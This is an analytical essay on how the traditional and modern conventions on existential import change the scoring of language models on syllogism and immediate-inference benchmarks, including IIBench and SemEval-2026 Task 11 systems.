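The main prompt first asks the model whether the syllogism's major, middle and minor terms are empty sets, and tells it to keep that in mind when answering. Zang and colleagues added this step to make sure modern-looking answers weren't an accident of wording, but it draws the model's attention to the issue on which the two readings differ.

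It also makes the key harder to defend. If a model concludes that all three classes have members and, as instructed, applies that conclusion, it has good reason to accept all 24 forms, since all are valid when the classes have members. The modern key would mark nine of those answers wrong.

Zang and colleagues report results without the added question for the open models only. Some of them, again for English and non-empty minor terms, are:

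| Model | Plain prompt: traditional / modern | Main prompt: traditional / modern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 88.38% / 66.25% | 85.46% / 69.58% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 75.42% / 87.08% | 64.83% / 97.67% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 84.75% / 77.58% | 74.92% / 87.50% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 87.67% / 74.83% | 77.96% / 84.50% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.17% / 77.33% | 67.71% / 86.12% |
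| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 73.21% / 89.21% | 62.54% / 99.88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.58% / 63.33% | 99.08% / 63.00% |

Reasoning still makes a large difference to Qwen3-8B with the plain prompt, so the added question doesn't account for that result. Zang and colleagues also conclude that the question raises modern scores without changing a model's overall stance, but the table doesn't support this. The 14B, 32B and 30B-A3B reasoning models score higher on the traditional key with the plain prompt and higher on the modern key with the main prompt.

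GPT-5, Gemini and Claude have no plain-prompt result to compare. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the most puzzling case. In English, it rejected 97.33% of the disputed arguments when the minor term was non-empty but only 4.22% when it was empty. With the empty term, its modern score fell from 99.00% to 64.02% and its traditional score rose from 63.48% to 98.41%. The reversal also appears in Chinese, where the modern score fell from 89.20% to 63.48%.

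A model that took into account whether the classes have members would do the opposite. It would accept the disputed arguments when they do and reject some of them when the minor term is empty. Zang and colleagues suggest that a counterexample is harder to construct when there are no instances to think about. Gemini might also have treated an imaginary class as real for the sake of argument, as readers of fiction do. The study records only final verdicts, which don't favour either explanation. GPT-5 shows no such effect.

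The comparison between empty and non-empty terms has another weakness. Zang and colleagues varied the emptiness of the minor term alone, and describe the nine forms as the ones that fail when that term is empty, but only five of them do. Darapti, Felapton and Fesapo need the middle term to have members, and Bamalip needs the major term to have them, so the difference between the two sets of questions isn't a direct test of existential import for these four. A model that reasoned flawlessly from the actual facts would not get a perfect modern score on either set. If the middle and major terms always had members, it would score 62.5% on the non-empty questions, because it would accept every form, and 83.3% on the empty ones, because it would reject only the five forms that need the minor term to have members.

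### What the reasoning comparison shows about reinforcement learning

Zang and colleagues attribute the shift between the two Qwen3-8B results to reinforcement learning, which they think makes a model rely more on rule-like deduction. They cite two further experiments as evidence that neither prompting nor distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's output, is enough to produce the shift. Telling Qwen3-8B to think step by step, with its trained reasoning mode off, raised its modern score only from 69.58% to 72.58%. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, scored 88.50% on the modern key, while a Llama 70B model distilled from it scored 65.88%.

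The way Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B doesn't fit this explanation. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the flagship models went through the full four-stage process, which includes reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The dense models up to 14B (those that use all their parameters for every word) first trained on the flagships' responses, with and without reasoning, then generated their own responses and adjusted their probabilities to match a flagship's. So Qwen3-8B acquired its reasoning mode by distillation, which Zang and colleagues found insufficient in the DeepSeek models, though they caution that their result covers few models and one teacher.

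The two Qwen3-8B scores also come from the same weights. As *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains, users switch the reasoning off by placing an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's reply. The two scores are therefore good evidence that writing out a chain of reasoning changes this model's verdicts on disputed forms. They don't compare a model with reinforcement learning to one without it. Qwen3-32B doesn't provide that comparison either, although it did have its own reinforcement learning, because both of its modes come from the finished model.

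Reinforcement learning could still be the original source of the habit. The flagship models trained on 3,995 problems paired with verifiers, and the smaller models may have inherited whatever convention that training encouraged. Testing this would require comparing the same model, with the same prompt, immediately before and after reinforcement learning.

Later work suggests that the preference for formal rules extends beyond syllogisms. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested open models on 200 inferences of ten kinds, some of which are valid in textbook logic but unacceptable in ordinary conversation. In one example, the premise is that 2 + 2 is not 5, and the conclusion is that if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is outside. Reasoning models accepted almost all inferences of this kind. They are valid because textbook logic counts a conditional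 as true when its first part is false, and the same rule makes "all unicorns are hairy" true on the modern reading.

Models without trained reasoning often came closer to everyday judgment when told to think step by step, including some that shared a base model with a reasoning variant. Those variants went through separate later training, so this comparison is better evidence about the effects of training than the Qwen3-8B switch is, though it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning from the other differences. Ozeki and colleagues did not test existential import, so their results support a general leaning towards formal logic but don't show how strongly it applies to the nine forms.

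### Whether the models are "evolving"

The full title of the Probe study calls the pattern an "evolution" of logical reasoning, and Zang and colleagues compare it with the human move from intuitive inference to rigorous formal systems. They suggest larger models have to adopt modern logic to solve more complex problems. OpenAI's models fit the pattern. On English questions with non-empty terms, the modern score is 68.75% for GPT-4o, 82.38% for GPT-4.1, and 100% for both o3 and GPT-5.

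Other families show different patterns. Among Qwen3's dense models with reasoning on, the modern score peaks at 97.67% for the 8B model, then falls to 87.50% at 14B and 84.50% at 32B. The 235B model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, scores 97.75%. On English questions with empty terms, the modern score fell from 89.50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 64.02% for Gemini 3, and from 89.42% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 78.40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama and Gemma stayed close to the traditional key at every size that gave reasonably coherent answers.

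Base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants, don't reliably predict the outcome either. Zang and colleagues argue that Qwen3-8B shifted easily because its base model already leaned toward modern logic. In English with non-empty terms, that base model rejected 42.60% of the disputed arguments and 16.40% of the shared ones, but in Chinese it rejected less than 5% of either. The 30B-A3B base model rejected only 3.24% of the disputed arguments in English, yet its Instruct version reached a modern score of 98.50%. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's influence is "strong but not absolute".

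Calling the change an evolution also implies that the modern answer is more advanced. The traditional reading can be just as rigorous once its existence assumptions are explicit, and the study doesn't test whether adopting the modern convention helps models solve harder problems. Models may just be picking up the convention used in the mathematical and technical material they train on. That is consistent with Zang and colleagues' finding that errors cluster in particular forms, which they attribute to the training data.

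Another experiment gives the strongest reason to doubt that GPT-5 has settled on modern logic. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms against the traditional key, which counts 24 as valid. A model that rejected the nine disputed forms could score at most 247 out of 256, or 96.5%. GPT-5 scored between 98.0% and 100%, depending on whether the terms were ordinary words or various kinds of symbol. At 98.0% it made five errors, so it agreed with the key on at least four of the nine disputed forms, and at 100% it agreed on all of them.

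Dong and colleagues framed the task as satisfiability (whether a set of statements can all be true together), which may have prompted GPT-5 to assume that the classes had members. The two groups may also have used different settings. Even so, the same model scored near-perfectly under two incompatible answer keys, so a key that matches its answers in one test may not match them in another.

### Datasets that assumed existence without saying so

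The convention matters for older results too, because most syllogism datasets never mentioned it. In *Categorical Syllogisms Revisited*, Zong and Lin (2024) reviewed six syllogism datasets and two broader logic datasets. They found that nearly all earlier work implicitly assumed existential import, except a 2023 dataset by Ando and colleagues. They advised researchers to state the assumption when releasing a dataset, since it affects which syllogisms count as valid.

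An unstated assumption distorts a score more when the disputed forms appear more often. They make up 37.5% of the questions in the Probe study but only 3.5% of a test that covers all 256 forms equally. On that test, a model that always follows modern logic would still score very well under the traditional standard. Zong and Lin used GPT-4 to identify the forms in SylloFigure, a dataset based on human-written sentences, and GPT-4 assigned disputed forms to 40 of the 868 test items. That count is a rough estimate, because GPT-4 identified the form correctly in only 44.8% of their textbook examples.

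Small percentages can still mislead when researchers examine errors one form at a time. Zong and Lin found that GPT-4 made almost no mistakes when both premises were "all" statements, while GPT-4o did badly on AAI in figures 3 and 4 (Darapti and Bamalip). Both forms are disputed, so some of GPT-4o's apparent mistakes may have been correct by the modern standard.

A formal definition of each statement isn't enough to follow Zong and Lin's advice. Their own review defines "all S are P" as S ⊆ P (S is a subset of P) and counts 24 valid forms. But the empty set is a subset of every set, so only 15 forms are valid under this definition unless the terms must also be non-empty. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) uses the same definition for a test of 160 syllogisms, each labeled valid or invalid in the answer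 key.

A similar mismatch appears in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), which names first-order logic as a rigorous framework for defining validity. It counts 27 of the 64 possible premise pairs as having a valid conclusion, which is the total in traditional logic. With the usual first-order translations and no added existence premises, the total is 22, because the premises of Darapti, Felapton and Fesapo no longer yield a conclusion. These three forms account for all five missing pairs, since the premises of Felapton and Fesapo can each come in either order.

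## A benchmark built on the traditional square of opposition

An unstated convention can distort scores on single-premise inferences as well as on syllogisms. In *Immediate Inference*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) present IIBench, a benchmark of 5,284 questions, most of which ask what follows from one categorical statement. They conclude that even leading models have systematic deficiencies in elementary logic. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored only 77.1% on the relations in the square of opposition. But nearly all its errors came on questions where the traditional and modern readings give different answers.

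### The questions and the scoring

The core of IIBench has 4,900 questions. In 3,800 of them the model has to transform a statement by conversion, obversion or contraposition. The other 1,100 give a premise and ask about a second statement with the same subject and predicate. Another 384 questions, outside the core, are syllogisms with reworded premises.

Some of the terms are real classes from Wikidata, such as "child" and "human". Others are mismatched dictionary words or random strings. A model can't tell from general knowledge whether a class named by a random string has any members.

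For the 1,100 judgments, the model is prompted to assume the premise "is true in classical categorical logic". It must answer "True" if the second statement must be true, "False" if it must be false, and "Undetermined" otherwise. A script compares the answer with the key. For transformations, the model must write one sentence in a fixed template or state that no valid result exists. The script ignores punctuation and cancels double negations, but the sentence must have the same quantifier, subject and predicate as the key.

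Jiang and colleagues tested o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do, but they still show how the key works.

### Where o3's errors fall

The traditional reading settles four types of question that the modern reading leaves undetermined, because there may be no S. Multiplying o3's percentages by the number of questions of each type gives these counts:

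| Premise | Statement to judge | Questions | Traditional key | Modern key | o3 correct by the traditional key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All S are P | No S are P | 101 | False | Undetermined | 23 (22.8%) |
| All S are P | Some S are P | 100 | True | Undetermined | 38 (38.0%) |
| No S are P | All S are P | 87 | False | Undetermined | 31 (35.6%) |
| No S are P | Some S are not P | 77 | True | Undetermined | 22 (28.6%) |
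| Any of the four forms | Its contradictory | 370 | False | False | 370 |
| Some S are P, or some S are not P | Anything except its contradictory | 365 | Undetermined | Undetermined | 364 |

o3 made 252 errors in total, and 251 of them are in the first four rows. If it answered "undetermined" in all 251 cases, the modern key would mark those answers right and its 114 traditional answers wrong. Its score would then be 985 out of 1,100, or 89.5%.

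That assumption is plausible but unconfirmed. Jiang and colleagues describe o3 as defaulting to uncertainty. They also reran the questions with an added instruction to think step by step internally. o3 was wrong both times on about 170 questions, and it repeated the same wrong answer on virtually all of them. A mixture of "undetermined" and reversed truth values would probably have varied more. In any case, the modern key gives o3 a higher score than the traditional one as long as more than 114 of the 251 answers were "undetermined".

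Changing the key also reverses the ranking of the two best-known reasoning models in the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the traditional answer to all but two of these questions, scoring 99.8%. Under the modern key it would score about 67%, more than 20 points below o3.

The modern key does favour cautious models. A model that answered "undetermined" to every question would score 66.4% under the modern key and 33.2% under the traditional one. But o3 wasn't indiscriminately cautious, since it gave the correct definite answer to all 370 questions about contradictories, where both readings require one.

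### Unstable standards or a different convention

Jiang and colleagues take the results as evidence that models apply unstable logical standards. They point out that o3 does much better on undetermined questions than on "logically straightforward" ones, such as judging "no S are P" when all S are P. They attribute this to o3 defaulting to uncertainty instead of carrying out the derivation. Their comparison leaves out the contradictories, which also require a derivation and which o3 answered perfectly. If o3 abstained too often, it would probably make some errors there too, whereas a preference for the modern reading would not cause any.

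Their case for instability is stronger. Between the two runs, o3's score barely changed, from 77.1% to 77.8%, but about 156 answers switched between right and wrong. If its answers to the undisputed questions stayed nearly perfect, it switched on roughly 43% of the disputed ones. Choosing a convention at random for each question, with the modern one chosen about two times in three, would produce a similar rate. So o3 did not follow either convention reliably, even though its errors were confined to the questions on which the conventions differ.

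The wording of the question may also have influenced which reading o3 chose. "Some S are P" and "no S are P" are contradictories on both readings, so a model that consistently used one reading should do equally well on both questions when the premise is "all S are P". But o3 scored 38.0% on one and 22.8% on the other.

Jiang and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from conversion. Logicians call the step from "all S are P" to "some P are S" *conversion by limitation* because the conclusion is weaker than the premise. This step also requires S to have a member. o3 gave the traditional answer 96.8% of the time, although the correct answer on the modern reading is that no valid conversion exists.

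One possible explanation is that the two prompts suggest different standards. The conversion prompt asks for a named textbook operation, and the textbook rule for "all" statements is conversion by limitation. The judgment prompt asks what "must be true given the premise", which could lead a model to look for counterexamples, including cases where a class is empty. No experiment tested this explanation. If it is right, o3 was responding to inconsistent clues in the prompts about which logic to use.

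GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave the expected conversion from "all" to "some" only 2.0% of the time, compared with 99.7% for conversions from "some" to "some". About 400 of its 406 conversion errors therefore involve existential import. Most conversion errors of this kind seem to have been the reply "no valid conversion", which the modern key would accept. If so, GPT-4.1's conversion score would rise from 69% to about 98% under that key. Jiang and colleagues count this reply as a refusal or formatting error.

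But modern logic doesn't account for the rest of GPT-4.1's results. It scored only 42.7% on contraposition, so it must have missed more than half of the questions where both readings allow an answer. The script may have caused some of those misses, since it rejects equivalent sentences with a different quantifier. In a passage where they single out GPT-4.1, Jiang and colleagues report that abstentions make up only 53.8% of the errors in the judgment task. Under their key, a model that simply followed the modern reading would err only by abstaining.

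The four open models scored 0% on converting "all" to "some", and GPT-4.1 scored 2%. But the open models' most common conversion error was using the wrong quantifier, as in concluding "all P are S" from "all S are P", which is invalid on both readings. Under a different answer key, many of GPT-4.1's answers would be marked correct, but few of the open models' would. The benchmark's accuracy figures don't show this difference.

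### What "classical categorical logic" leaves open

The prompts include nothing about whether a class can be empty. Jiang and colleagues name an existential-import convention only in their error analysis, where they explain why a model was wrong to answer "undetermined". The model was given the premise "All wrong bishop are bishop" ("wrong bishop" is a chess endgame term) and had to judge whether some wrong bishops are bishops.

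The phrase "classical categorical logic" is ambiguous. Philosophers usually use "classical logic" for the standard modern system, which rejects the disputed inferences, but "categorical" suggests the older theory of syllogisms. Gemini's answers show that a model can consistently interpret the phrase in the traditional sense.

The same ambiguity appears in Copi's *Introduction to logic*, a textbook that Jiang and colleagues cite for their definitions. The book covers categorical statements under the heading "Classical Logic". Its chapter on them first teaches the traditional square and then adopts the modern reading, and the next chapter lists exactly 15 valid syllogisms. In an exercise just before the change, readers assume that "No scientists are philosophers" is true and decide whether other statements, including "Some scientists are not philosophers", are true, false or undetermined. That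 statement is true by the rules taught up to that point, but undetermined by the rules in the next few pages. IIBench has the same kind of question, so a model that had learned the whole book would still need to know which reading to apply.

The paper's account of its logic is also inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues describe traditional logic as a fragment of first-order logic, but first-order logic doesn't allow the disputed inferences without an extra premise that the relevant class has members. They justify conversion by limitation on the grounds that a subset must overlap the class that contains it, which is false when the subset is empty.

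### Inconsistencies in the key

A benchmark can reasonably adopt the traditional reading, but it then has to apply it throughout. IIBench accepts conversion by limitation and rejects *contraposition by limitation*, although the second inference follows from the first. Copi's example starts with wrestlers:

1. No wrestlers are weaklings.
2. So all wrestlers are non-weaklings (by obversion).
3. So some non-weaklings are wrestlers (by conversion by limitation).
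4. So some non-weaklings are not non-wrestlers (by obversion).

The only existence assumption needed is that there are wrestlers. Copi lists the inference from line 1 to line 4 as valid on the traditional view. Philosophy Pages' *Immediate Inferences* traces both limited inferences to subalternation and rejects both when it adopts the modern reading. Jiang and colleagues argue that contraposition fails for "no" statements because "all" statements have no valid conversion. Yet their key gives credit for converting "all" statements by limitation in 408 other questions.

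The inconsistency affects 50 questions, for which the answer key accepts only "no valid contraposition". Gemini got five of them right, a score of 10% that Jiang and colleagues call a "catastrophic failure". Gemini made roughly 60 errors across all 3,800 transformations, and 45 of them were on these questions.

Gemini may have given the limited contrapositive in those 45 cases, which would fit its traditional answers elsewhere. It may instead have given an invalid answer, such as "no non-weaklings are non-wrestlers". The published scores don't distinguish between the two, so the key's inconsistency is only a possible explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0% on the same questions and GPT-4.1 scored 6%.

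The syllogism questions also have a problem with existential import. Jiang and colleagues thought the forms with a "some" premise were the ones that required it, so they checked whether a class had real members only for those forms. But the nine disputed forms have only universal premises, so the check skipped every form that needed it.

The syllogism scoring also penalises some correct conclusions. One question asks what follows from the premises "All rugby union are rugby" and "All Rugby à 5 are rugby union". The answer key gives "Some Rugby à 5 are rugby". The conclusion "All Rugby à 5 are rugby" is stronger and is valid on both readings, but the script marks it wrong because it accepts only conclusions equivalent to the one in the key.

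This happens because the benchmark treats each of the 24 traditional forms as a separate question. Barbara and its weakened version, Barbari, have the same premises, but the key requires "all" for Barbara and "some" for Barbari, and the prompt doesn't specify which to give. Four other pairs have the same problem, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same pattern of premises can match the key on at most 19 of the 24 forms, or 79.2%.

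### Training on the benchmark's answers

Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on new labelled questions built by the same rules, without using a grader to score the models' own attempts. They don't report the learning rate or the number of passes over the data. The single-premise set had 768 examples, split equally between conversion, obversion and contraposition. The syllogism and first-order logic sets were the same size.

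| Training data | Qwen: single-premise score | Qwen: syllogism score | Llama: single-premise score | Llama: syllogism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.27% | 35.00% | 31.27% | 33.54% |
| Single-premise transformations | 91.35% | 32.08% | 90.47% | 31.87% |
| Syllogisms | 33.78% | 77.08% | 35.00% | 80.83% |
| Both of these | 78.92% | 79.79% | 79.12% | 78.96% |
| First-order logic | 44.94% | 42.29% | 39.31% | 35.83% |

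After training on a few hundred examples, both models nearly matched the answer key on single-premise questions. Their syllogism scores fell slightly, which fits poorly with the claim that single-premise inferences are the foundation of syllogistic reasoning. The models trained on syllogisms all scored between about 77% and 81%, near the 79.2% limit. If the test contains the 24 forms in equal numbers, many of their remaining errors may come from the conflicting labels for identical premise patterns.

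Jiang and colleagues base the claim partly on transfer to other tests. After single-premise training, both models improved on all seven other reasoning benchmarks, but some gains were tiny. Qwen gained 0.33 points on two of the benchmarks, which is one extra correct answer on each if they had 300 questions, as the scores suggest. Llama's largest gain, 10 points on a test of multi-step deduction, is harder to dismiss.

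The paper also relies on correlations across the eight original models. Single-premise scores correlate strongly with scores on several formal reasoning tests, but stronger models tend to do better at most things, so this doesn't show that one skill produces the other. The exception is a test of non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, where the correlation is −0.63. Gemini, the best model on IIBench, scored 58.3% on this test, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.3%.

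Jiang and colleagues see a trade-off between following rules rigidly and revising conclusions flexibly. Such a trade-off may exist, but with only eight models the correlation falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 0.71. The training experiment could have tested the idea directly by checking whether single-premise training lowered non-monotonic scores, but they left the non-monotonic benchmark out of the evaluation.

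They didn't measure how training affected performance on disputed questions either. The training set included conversion questions, where the answer key accepts the step from "all" to "some", but no questions about the square of opposition. The results give only a single score for all single-premise questions, so they don't show whether learning the traditional answer in one format changed the models' judgments in the other.

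Qwen's score of 91.35% limits how many modern answers it could have given after training. In the full benchmark, 773 of the 4,900 core questions (408 conversions and 365 judgments) have different traditional and modern answers. If the test had the same mix, Qwen would have made about 424 errors, so it would have given the traditional answer to at least 349 disputed questions. The score doesn't show which ones, or how Qwen would have answered them before training. The scores of the models trained on first-order logic, whose standard rules favour the modern answers, have the same limitation. Their single-premise scores rose by 6 to 8 points under the traditional key, but the models could still have shifted towards modern answers on the disputed questions.

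## A shared task whose solvers were fitted to the answer key

Builders can fit a system to an answer key by fine-tuning it. They can also study the labels, work out which convention produced them, and program that convention in, as some teams did in SemEval-2026 Task 11. SemEval is an annual series of competitions in which research groups tackle the same language-processing problem with the same data.

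### The task and how the organisers scored it

According to the SemEval task page, entrants must judge whether a syllogism is formally valid, regardless of whether it is believable. Language models tend to overrate arguments that fit world knowledge and underrate those that don't, a bias called the *content effect*. In one training item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid.

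The organisers released 960 English training items, divided almost equally into four groups: valid and believable, valid and unbelievable, invalid and believable, and invalid and unbelievable. In Subtask 1, entrants judge the validity of 191 new English items. Subtask 2 adds irrelevant premises, and entrants must also pick out the relevant ones. Subtasks 3 and 4 repeat the first two in 12 languages.

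In Subtasks 1 and 3, the ranking depends on accuracy (Acc) and the measured content effect (CE), both on a scale of 0 to 100:

combined score = Acc / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

The organisers calculate CE by averaging the sizes of four differences in accuracy. Two are between believable and unbelievable arguments, one among valid arguments and one among invalid ones. The other two are between valid and invalid arguments, one among believable arguments and one among unbelievable ones. A system with perfect accuracy has a CE of 0 and a combined score of 100.

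### How entrants learned the convention

The task page covers the aims, languages, metrics and deadlines, but doesn't mention existential import. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* reports that the organisers, when asked by the Charles University team, confirmed that the task assumes it. Prover9, the theorem prover the team used, doesn't, so they wrote a program that adds the missing particular statements. Given the premise "all A are B", for example, the program can add "some A is B".

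Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, inferred the answer key's convention from its labels. They searched the 960 items for two of the disputed forms, Darapti and Felapton, and found no Darapti and seven candidates for Felapton, all marked valid. They concluded that the key was Aristotelian and added existence clauses to their solver.

Seven such labels are good evidence against a modern key. But Felapton is valid under every convention in the earlier table except the modern one, so the labels don't show which of the others the organisers used. Akinfaderin and Diallo also evaluated the system on the same 960 items. They used cross-validation to keep the choice of models separate from the evaluation, but they had already chosen the logic by inspecting the whole dataset. The effect on accuracy is probably small because only seven items are involved.

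Two teams avoided the question by using a list of valid forms. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in standard wording. A program then identified the mood and figure and looked them up in a table of 24 valid forms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also used a table of what they call the "24 classically valid forms". Both systems scored 100 on Subtask 1.

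In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) never mention existential import. They fine-tuned small language models on the organisers' items and on syllogisms that a program generated from all 256 forms. Their system scored 100 on Subtasks 1, 2 and 3. It must have learned the answer key's convention on existential import from the training labels, without anyone stating it.

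The organisers could have settled the matter by stating their standard in a sentence, as *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) does for its syllogism benchmark. The benchmark's labels assume non-empty terms, and a valid argument is defined as one whose conclusion holds in every non-empty interpretation that satisfies the premises.

### Roses, flowers and a missing tree

In FregeLogic, five combinations of language model and prompt vote on each argument. If the vote is 3–2, the decision passes to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. A language model first extracts the terms and the type of each statement. Z3 then looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and the argument is valid if there is none. (If the premises contradict each other, the majority vote stands.)

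The vote was 3–2 on 76 of the 960 items. Z3 overruled the majority on 30 of them, correctly on 19 and wrongly on 11. All 11 mistakes were arguments that the key marks valid and Z3 rejected. Akinfaderin and Diallo blame faulty extraction for every one of them and rule out errors in their logical encoding. But one of the three examples they print would fail even with perfect extraction:

1. Anything that is a rose is a flower.
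2. Under no circumstances is a flower a tree.
3. So some trees are not roses.

They label this argument Felapton, but it is Calemos, or AEO in figure 4. The minor term is "trees", and the conclusion follows only if there is at least one tree. FregeLogic adds existence clauses for the subjects of universal statements, which guarantee that a rose and a flower exist, but not that a tree does. In a world that contains only one rose, which is a flower, both premises and both existence clauses are true but the conclusion is false. Z3 would find this counterexample and return "invalid", even if the language model had extracted the argument accurately.

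Akinfaderin and Diallo suggest that the model may have swapped the subject and predicate of the second premise. This mistake would have led to the right answer. "No trees are flowers" rules out the same things as "no flowers are trees", but its subject is "trees", so the solver would have added the missing tree. That tree is not a flower, so it can't be a rose.

Extraction errors probably explain many of Z3's other mistakes. Used alone on all the items, Z3 was right on 97.6% of the invalid arguments but only 52.2% of the valid ones. The extraction prompt tells the model to copy terms exactly from the text, so "rose" and "roses" could become two unrelated terms, which would usually make a valid argument come out as invalid. Another of the printed examples begins "There are no humans that are not made of glass" and concludes that some indestructible things are humans. This form, Bamalip, is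 also disputed because it requires at least one human to exist. Here the existence clause guarantees that, provided the model correctly extracts the first premise as "all humans are made of glass".

The printed encoding is itself ambiguous. Akinfaderin and Diallo write "All S are P" as:

∀x: S(x) → P(x) ∧ ∃x: S(x)

By the usual rule, "and" binds more tightly than "if … then". The formula then means that if something is an S, it is a P and there is an S. Read this way, the existence clause has no effect, because it applies only when there is already an S. All nine disputed forms would remain invalid. The intended formula must be:

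(∀x (Sx → Px)) ∧ ∃x Sx

The program probably uses the intended version, since Akinfaderin and Diallo report validating the encoding against the task's labels. The paper doesn't link to the code, so readers can't check which version it uses.

It is also unclear whether the existence clause applies to conclusions. The paper gives one formula for each type of statement and makes no exception for conclusions. If the program uses the same formulas for them, it will reject the undisputed form Camenes as well as Calemos, as does the convention that puts existence clauses on both A and E. Depending on how the code handles brackets and conclusions, FregeLogic's solver accepts 15, 22 or 23 of the traditional forms, but never all 24.

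Muhamad and colleagues don't have this problem because their table includes Calemos, but the Charles University program might. The particular statement that corresponds to "no flowers are trees" is "some flowers are not trees", which guarantees that a flower exists but not that a tree does. If the program adds only statements of this kind, it will reject the rose argument too.

### An argument that follows but isn't on the list

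FregeLogic could fix its treatment of Calemos by assuming that all three classes have members, but its logic still wouldn't match the answer key. Muhamad and colleagues print an item that amounts to this:

1. No bikes are cars.
2. All bikes are vehicles.
3. So some vehicles are bikes.

The key marks the argument for "some vehicles are bikes" invalid, but if there are any bikes, that conclusion follows from the second premise alone. The same two premises also support "some vehicles are not cars", and that argument is Felapton, the form that Akinfaderin and Diallo found marked valid. Felapton works because at least one bike exists, and that bike is a vehicle and not a car. The same bike makes "some vehicles are bikes" true, so no assumption about which classes have members can justify accepting one conclusion and rejecting the other.

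Muhamad and colleagues' program matches the key because it checks the argument's form first. It looks for a middle term, which can't appear in the conclusion. "Bikes" appears in all three statements, so the program finds no middle term and returns "invalid" without checking the table. Muhamad and colleagues explain that the conclusion doesn't follow "without assuming existential import", but nine of the 24 forms in their table require that assumption.

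They also cite this item as evidence of plausibility bias, because Gemini called the argument valid when asked directly. Bias could explain that answer, since the conclusion is obviously true, but a model that consistently assumed existential import would give the same answer.

The label is defensible if "valid" means "a valid syllogism in the traditional sense", because the argument has no middle term and its first premise contributes nothing. But the task, as described on its page, is to judge the formal validity of arguments, and a redundant premise doesn't make an argument invalid. The organisers rely on this in Subtask 2, where they add irrelevant premises to valid arguments and still count the arguments as valid. By the same principle, the premise "no bikes are cars" is irrelevant and doesn't affect this argument's validity.

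"Aristotelian" could mean either of two standards in this competition. A theorem prover with existence assumptions tests whether the conclusion must be true when the premises are. A lookup table tests whether the argument belongs to one of 24 forms. The two agree on every properly formed syllogism if the prover assumes that all three classes have members. On the bikes item, however, only the table gives the expected answer.

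### Sorting the Charles University errors

The Charles University team ran into the same difficulty. They used the first 500 training items as a validation set and examined every error their system made on Subtask 1, both there and in the test set. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* attributes most of the errors to the labels or to differences between kinds of logic:

| Cause given by the team | Validation errors | Test errors |
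|---|---|---|
| Wrong label in the dataset | 10 | 0 |
| Ambiguity between kinds of logic | 9 | 6 |
| Clear error by the system | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 10 |

The wrong labels are mistakes under either reading. In one item, every animal is flightless and every bird is an animal, so there are no birds that are not flightless. The key marks this invalid, although it is Barbara with a double negative in the conclusion. Ten such labels in 500 items is 2%, but the true rate may be higher because the team checked only items where their system disagreed with the key, so they would have missed any wrong label that their system matched.

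Three of the nine ambiguous validation items were arguments that the team considered valid in first-order logic but not proper syllogisms. One has the same form as the bikes argument: no birds are fish, and every bird is a type of animal, so a portion of animals are birds. First-order logic alone doesn't validate it, because there might be no birds. It becomes valid only when the team's program adds the existence assumption, so the system's answer counted as a failure because it applied the convention the organisers had confirmed.

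Another of the three items is a less convincing example of ambiguity. Its premises are that every ocean is a body of water and that any sea is part of an ocean, and its conclusion is that all seas are bodies of water. The team says the item isn't a valid syllogism because it uses "part of" as a predicate. But it isn't valid in first-order logic either, unless the translation treats being part of an ocean as being an ocean. A horse's leg, for example, is part of an animal but isn't an animal. The key's label, "invalid", is therefore right in either logic, and the system seems to have mistranslated the item.

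The other six depend on English wording. Five contain a premise that begins "It is not true that any", as in this example:

1. It is not true that any flower is a plant.
2. All things that are roses are flowers.
3. Thus, some roses are not plants.

The system took the first premise to mean that not all flowers are plants. The conclusion then doesn't follow, because the flowers that aren't plants might not be roses. In the key, the premise means that no flowers are plants, which makes the argument Celaront, another disputed form. To reach the expected answer, a system has to choose the right meaning of "any" and assume that roses exist.

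The last of the six has the premise "Something that is a living organism is a mammal". The system treated this as a claim about every living organism, so it accepted the conclusion that all people are mammals. The key treats it as a claim about some living organisms, which makes the argument invalid.

The team describes these six as ambiguities between types of logic, but first-order logic can express both meanings of each sentence. The six are closer to the "bank" example than to a dispute over which inferences are valid, and the organisers could fix them by rewording the premises.

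One of the clear errors is in the translation of an argument that no computers are tablets and all tablets are electronic devices, so some electronic devices are not computers. The language model translated "not composed of computers" as a new predicate, "noncomputer", with no connection to "computer" in the premises. The argument is a Fesapo syllogism, which also depends on existential import, so even a correct translation would fail without the assumption that there are tablets.

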